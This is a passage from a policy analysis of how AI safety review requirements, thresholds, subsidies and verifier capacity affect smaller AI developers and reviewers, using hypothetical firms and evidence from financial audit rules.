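The choice of reviewer affects three groups of smaller firms with different interests. Smaller developers need reviews they can afford, because a review or a fine that a company of Oxbow's size would barely notice could ruin a much smaller one. Small specialist reviewers want a fair chance of getting the work. Other firms, such as start-ups that build products on somebody else's model, will be affected by standards they had no part in writing.

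### What a review costs a small developer

Suppose a review costs $2 million whatever the size of the developer:

| Developer's yearly revenue | Review's share of revenue |
| --- | --- |
| $20 million | 10 percent |
| $500 million | 0.4 percent |
| $50 billion | 0.004 percent |

Reviewers would charge a small company somewhat less, because it has fewer models and records to review. But much of the cost is fixed, since they have to understand a model and design a test of its safeguards no matter how few customers it has.

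A company with $20 million in revenue would pay $2 million for an independent audit. A licensed verifier might charge less if it had to compete for the company's business, but it would also pass on the cost of getting its licence. A government agency could review the company at public expense, but the company might earn nothing from its only product while it waited. Under company-led review, employing three internal auditors at $300,000 each would cost the company 4.5 percent of its revenue.

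Comparing the fee with revenue can exaggerate the burden, because a company with little revenue still needs substantial funding to train a very large model. *SB 53 FAQs* reports an expert estimate that a training run at the law's threshold, 10²⁶ operations, would cost in the high tens of millions of dollars. A $2 million review would add 2.5 percent to the cost of an $80 million run. It would add 25 percent to a run a tenth as large, if that run cost a tenth as much. The burden on small developers is therefore a much stronger objection to a low threshold than to a high one.

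### Would incumbents gain from costly reviews?

A company can profit from a rule that raises its own costs if the rule hurts its competitors more. The economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman set out this theory of "raising rivals' costs" in 1983. Higher costs force rivals to charge more, produce less or leave the market, and the incumbent can then raise its own price. In the simplest case, the incumbent gains if

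Δp > ΔAC

where Δp is the price increase it can charge while selling as much as before, and ΔAC is the increase in its own average cost. The rivals don't have to go bankrupt, and the incumbent doesn't have to sell at a loss to beat them.

In a case that reached the US Supreme Court in 1965, a small coal company claimed that the miners' union and the large mining companies had agreed on wages that small mines couldn't afford. The large companies had more machines and needed fewer workers per ton, so high wages hurt them less.

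A $2 million review would cost Oxbow 0.01 percent of its $20 billion revenue. Oxbow would gain from mandatory reviews if they let it raise prices by more than that. But losing Tarn as a competitor might not let Oxbow raise prices at all, because its customers could still switch to another large developer or to an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Oxbow would benefit more from rules that drove open-weight models off the market than from rules that only burdened Tarn.

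Good evidence that an incumbent is using regulation to weaken its competitors would show that it pushed for an expensive requirement and opposed a cheaper one that protected the public equally well. It would also show that prices rose or competitors left the market after the rule took effect. A large company's support for regulation isn't enough evidence, because the company may want the rule to make its rivals act safely.

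David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, raised a similar concern on November 30, 2026, after Anthropic's chief executive called for federal safety legislation. He warned that a proposed threshold of 10²⁵ operations could burden smaller developers and help better-funded ones, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. Leading models are trained with about 10²⁷ operations, so the threshold would cover models trained with a hundredth as much computing power.

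Sacks is right that smaller firms would find the cost hardest to bear, but the companies' record so far doesn't fit the theory well. In 2025 Anthropic proposed a transparency law that would spare smaller developers, with suggested thresholds such as $100 million in yearly revenue or $1 billion in yearly spending. OpenAI supports the FRONTIER Act, which reserves its most demanding review for the largest companies. It would be useful to test whether supporters of a 10²⁵ threshold would accept free reviews for small developers, because a company that only wanted safer models would have little reason to object.

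### Where the laws draw the line

Most of the American rules combine a test of computing power with a test of size:

| Rule | Computing power used in training | Size test | What developers above both tests must do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than $500 million in revenue in the previous year | Publish and follow a safety framework |
| New York RAISE Act | Same | Same | Same |
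| FRONTIER Act, large developers | More than 10²⁶ | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Also hire a compliance auditor every year |
| FRONTIER Act, very large developers | More than 10²⁶ | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | Also hire a licensed verifier |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | More than 10²⁵, as a presumption | None, but small companies can comply in simpler ways | Assess and reduce systemic risks |

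According to Singer, Bateman and colleagues, SB 53 also inspired Illinois's SB 315, whose yearly audits will apply to large developers.

In California, a developer that meets the computing threshold but not the revenue threshold has lighter duties. It must publish basic facts about each new model, report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. An earlier draft of SB 53 set the revenue threshold at $100 million. Legislators raised it to $500 million in response to opponents' concerns, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

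The EU's Code of Practice lets small and medium-sized companies ask the AI Office for help with some measures, but they still have to address the same risks as larger companies. A model above the computing threshold is only presumed dangerous enough to be covered. Its developer can argue otherwise, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold that is just as capable.

Sources disagree about which companies met the criteria of California's law when it was new, partly because developers rarely publish how much computing power they use. *SB 53 FAQs* names only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known to qualify, at a time when the revenue threshold was still $100 million. The United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency* counts three models. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* estimates that the law covers five to eight companies, but also says no existing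 model had reached 10²⁶ operations, which is wrong if OpenAI and xAI had passed that threshold. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, was below the threshold in 2025, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025).

Revenue is a poor measure of what a developer can afford or how much danger it could create. Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist co-founded, had raised about $3 billion by 2025 without releasing a product. California wouldn't treat such a company as a large developer until it had $500 million in revenue, however much computing power it used. The FRONTIER Act adds a spending test, but a developer must meet both tests to count as large, so a company could spend $5 billion on AI, sell almost nothing and need neither a framework nor an auditor. Covering any company that met either test would fix this, although the revenue threshold would then have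 to be higher to spare ordinary small businesses.

A start-up could also exceed the revenue threshold because of its owners. Both SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act count the revenue of affiliates, and Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* warns that these could include major investors. But SB 53 defines an affiliate by control, so an investor with a small stake and no power over the company shouldn't count.

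### What happened when small companies escaped an audit

The best evidence on exempting small companies comes from financial audits. Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires the managers of listed companies to assess the controls that keep their accounts accurate, and an outside auditor to report on those controls. Companies with less than $75 million in shares held by outside investors got repeated delays, and in 2010 Congress permanently exempted them from the auditor's report.

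The costs were a much heavier burden for small companies. In 2006 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, reported on companies that had complied with section 404. Those worth $75 million or less paid a median of $1.14 in audit fees for every $100 of revenue, compared with 13 cents for those worth more than $1 billion. However, these fees covered the whole audit, and small companies had paid relatively more even before the law.

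Peter Iliev (2010) isolated the effect of section 404 by comparing companies just above the cutoff, which had to comply, with otherwise similar companies just below it. He found that the rule made companies report their earnings more cautiously, as Congress intended, but on balance reduced the market value of small companies.

The exemption also had drawbacks. Weili Ge, Allison Koester and Sarah McVay (2017) estimated that exempt companies saved $388 million in audit fees between 2007 and 2014. But they also found that some of these companies had weak controls that went unreported and unfixed, and they linked these problems to $719 million in lost earnings. The loss estimate is less certain than the savings estimate because it relies on a model to predict which companies had unreported weaknesses. The GAO also found in 2013 that exempt companies had to correct published accounts more often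 than others. This is consistent with weaker controls, though small companies may make more mistakes for other reasons.

A sharp cutoff can also change how companies behave. Feng Gao, Joanna Wu and Jerold Zimmerman (2009) found signs that some small companies tried to stay exempt by investing less and paying more cash to shareholders. An AI developer near a threshold might similarly train a model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations or postpone sales until January.

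This evidence supports making reviews cheaper for small developers more than it supports exempting them. When a small company publishes bad accounts, much of the loss falls on its own investors, who knew about the exemption when they bought the shares. An unsafe AI model could kill people who never chose to take that risk. The financial evidence therefore probably understates the harm from exempting a dangerous developer, but it doesn't show how many small developers are dangerous.

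### How long smaller developers stay behind

Exemptions are safest if smaller developers remain well behind the frontier. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps of four to 14 months. Most of the leading Chinese models are open-weight. Some of their developers, such as Alibaba, are very large, so the seven-month average isn't a direct estimate for small firms. General capability is also only a rough guide to whether a model could help someone make a weapon.

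Seven months is still short compared with the time it takes to change a law. If an incumbent's model became dangerous in January, a developer below the threshold might have a similar one by August. California's Department of Technology will recommend changes to SB 53's thresholds only once a year, and the legislature would then have to pass them. The legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risks in the future.

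The FRONTIER Act would be even slower to cover smaller models. The bill lets the Commerce Department raise the thresholds but not lower them, so Congress would have to pass a new law to cover a model below them.

A fixed computing threshold can become wrong in two ways. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes that as computing gets cheaper, more developers may cross it, including companies the law wasn't meant for. Better training methods may also let dangerous models stay below it. The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* says that algorithmic efficiency often doubles every 16 months. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need 10²⁵ in about four and a half years. Epoch AI's researchers have estimated a doubling time closer to eight months for language models, which would cut this to a little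 over two years.

Revenue is a particularly bad guide to danger for open-weight models. A developer that gives its model away may earn little from it, and anyone who downloads the model can remove its filter. Oxbow can repair a weak filter after release, but Tarn couldn't repair copies that other people already had. Review before release therefore matters more for an open-weight model, and reviewers have to judge the model without its filter.

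Reviewing every developer in full would waste scarce experts, as supporters of exemptions argue, but small developers could take a cheap screening test first instead of being exempted. If 30 companies fell below the main threshold, full reviews at $2 million each would cost $60 million. Screening them all at $50,000 each, then fully reviewing one in ten, would cost $7.5 million. Screening would miss some dangerous models, so the pass mark should be set cautiously and the state should be able to order a full review after an incident.

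How much California will require of smaller developers is still unclear. The Governor of California describes the November proposals as baseline standards for "all AI developers", while UA.News describes duties on major developers. A bill could do both by applying a few basic rules to all developers and requiring continuous verification only for those whose models meet a capability threshold.

### Who should pay for small developers' reviews

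The best first step is to scale the review work to the danger, as Brundage and colleagues propose with their assurance levels. Financial regulators tried something similar in 2007, when they told auditors to concentrate on the riskiest controls and adapt their work to a company's size. In a survey by the Securities and Exchange Commission, the average cost of complying with section 404 then fell from about $2.9 million to $2.3 million. The change helped, but compliance was still expensive for small companies.

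Review costs could fall further if a government agency ran the screening tests itself, or if several small developers using the same open-weight model shared one review of it. Each developer would still need a check on its own changes, because further training can weaken a model's safeguards.

The state could also subsidise review fees for smaller firms. If five incumbents each had $20 billion in annual revenue, a 0.01 percent levy on that revenue would raise $10 million a year, enough to pay for five full reviews. Eligibility should depend on spending as well as revenue, so that a well-funded company doesn't qualify just because it has no sales. The state should also assign the reviewer, because a subsidised developer could otherwise shop for the most lenient one at public expense.

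California's November report instead proposes a surcharge on the fees AI companies pay auditors. According to CalMatters, the money would fund CalCompute, a planned public cloud meant to give people fairer access to computing power. The state's framework for creating CalCompute is due by January 1, 2027, according to the California Government Operations Agency's *Report Section 11546.8 of the Government Code*.

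CalCompute could help small developers test their models and small reviewers check them. Reviewers would then have an alternative to computing credits from the companies they review, such as the OpenAI credits METR used to investigate OpenAI's own agents. But a surcharge on audit fees is a poor way to fund CalCompute. If five developers each paid $10 million a year for audits, a 10 percent surcharge would raise $5 million, about 1 percent of the funding for Empire AI in New York.

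Like the fixed cost of a review, the surcharge would take a larger share of revenue from smaller firms. At 10 percent, it would add $200,000 to a $2 million review, which is 1 percent of Tarn's revenue and a negligible share of Oxbow's. It would also give developers another reason to buy a shorter review, or to avoid one if reviews were optional. A levy on large developers' revenue or computing power could raise more money without taxing the reviews the state wants them to buy.

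### Room for small reviewers

Small reviewers face fixed costs, including licence applications, insurance, secure offices and record-keeping. If these came to $500,000 a year, they would take about 17 percent of the income of a reviewer earning $3 million, but a negligible share of a Big Four accounting firm's income. Rules meant to keep out incompetent reviewers could therefore leave the work to large firms that know less about AI.

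The FRONTIER Act lets small specialists work on assessments without their own licence, because a licensed verifier can subcontract part of an assessment as long as the verifier remains fully responsible for the result. A ten-person biology laboratory could test Oxbow's filter under Alder's licence. The laboratory would still have to follow the same rules as Alder on conflicts of interest, qualifications and confidentiality for its part of the work. It would also depend on Alder for contracts, and Alder might stop hiring it if its findings annoyed Oxbow.

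Liability could be a bigger obstacle, since one lawsuit after a catastrophe would bankrupt a small reviewer. The US House bill would make licensed verifiers immune from claims over the catastrophic risks of models they have assessed, except for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury. This would help small verifiers enter the market, but it would also protect careless ones. The bill doesn't clearly extend the immunity to subcontractors, so the smallest firms might have the duties without the protection if they work as subcontractors. Compulsory insurance, with the government covering extreme losses, would give verifiers more reason to be careful than immunity would.

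Brundage and colleagues suggest an accreditation programme with tiers and specialty endorsements. A small laboratory could qualify to test biological safeguards without proving it could audit a whole company. This would add usable reviewers more safely than lowering the standard for everyone.

### Could incumbents tie up the reviewers?

If only a few organisations can review safety plans, an incumbent could hurt rivals by keeping those organisations busy. In a comparable case, Alcoa, once the only American producer of new aluminium, got power companies to promise not to supply other aluminium producers, which needed huge amounts of electricity for smelting. A court decree cancelled those promises in 1912.

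AI reviewers could be scarce even if nobody planned it. Suppose six qualified verifiers can each do two full reviews a year. If five incumbents each hire two verifiers, only two of the 12 reviews are left for other firms. Hiring two is good safety practice, but it could leave a smaller firm such as Tarn without a reviewer. Incumbents could also hire away a verifier's staff, or require anyone who has seen their secrets to avoid working with competitors for a year.

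There is no public evidence that a frontier developer has hired reviewers to keep them from working for other firms. OpenAI's four embedded assessors show how much work one company can give to a small field, but many safety advocates want developers to use several reviewers. Exclusive contracts, or review slots that a developer paid for but didn't use, would be much stronger evidence of an attempt to shut other firms out.

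A shortage of verifiers is riskier for newcomers when they have a deadline to hire one. Under the FRONTIER Act, the verifier requirement starts only after the government has licensed a verifier with room for a client. After that, a developer that grows into the top tier has 90 days to hire a verifier, even if none has room. Missing the deadline could cost it up to $1 million a day. The EU's Code instead excuses a developer that can't find a qualified outside evaluator after an early search, such as a public call lasting 20 business days. This is fairer to newcomers, but it also lets a developer go without outside review if its offer is too poor to attract an evaluator.

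Banning exclusive contracts and requiring verifiers to keep some of their time for smaller clients would help smaller firms find a verifier. If Tarn still couldn't find one within 60 days, a government agency should review its safety plan or assign someone else to do so. The FRONTIER Act would at least reveal the problem, because the GAO would have to report each year on verifiers' capacity and the barriers to new verifiers.

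### Seats for firms that can't send a lobbyist

Smaller firms can also lose when larger ones write the standards. The White House Accord leaves this work to six very large signatories. If customers or insurers later require everyone to meet those standards, Tarn could have to build a board committee and an internal audit team designed for a company a thousand times its size. California's SB 813 puts engineers from competing AI companies in its working groups, but those engineers could all come from incumbents.

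California's 14-member consortium planning CalCompute has four seats reserved for universities and laboratories, three for labour organisations and three for groups such as ethicists and consumer advocates, according to the statute's text on Counsel Stack. A standards body could similarly reserve seats for a small developer, a small reviewer and a business that uses other companies' models.

The body would have to pay the small developers' members. Half the time of an employee who costs $200,000 a year would take 0.5 percent of Tarn's revenue, while Oxbow could send ten people for less than it spends on a minor product launch. Members should also disclose who funds them, because an incumbent could pay a start-up association to ask for the weak limits the incumbent wanted on behalf of "small business". Small developers may want weak limits too, so their members shouldn't be able to relax the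 limit on risk because their company is small, but they should be able to show that a test is too expensive and propose a cheaper one.
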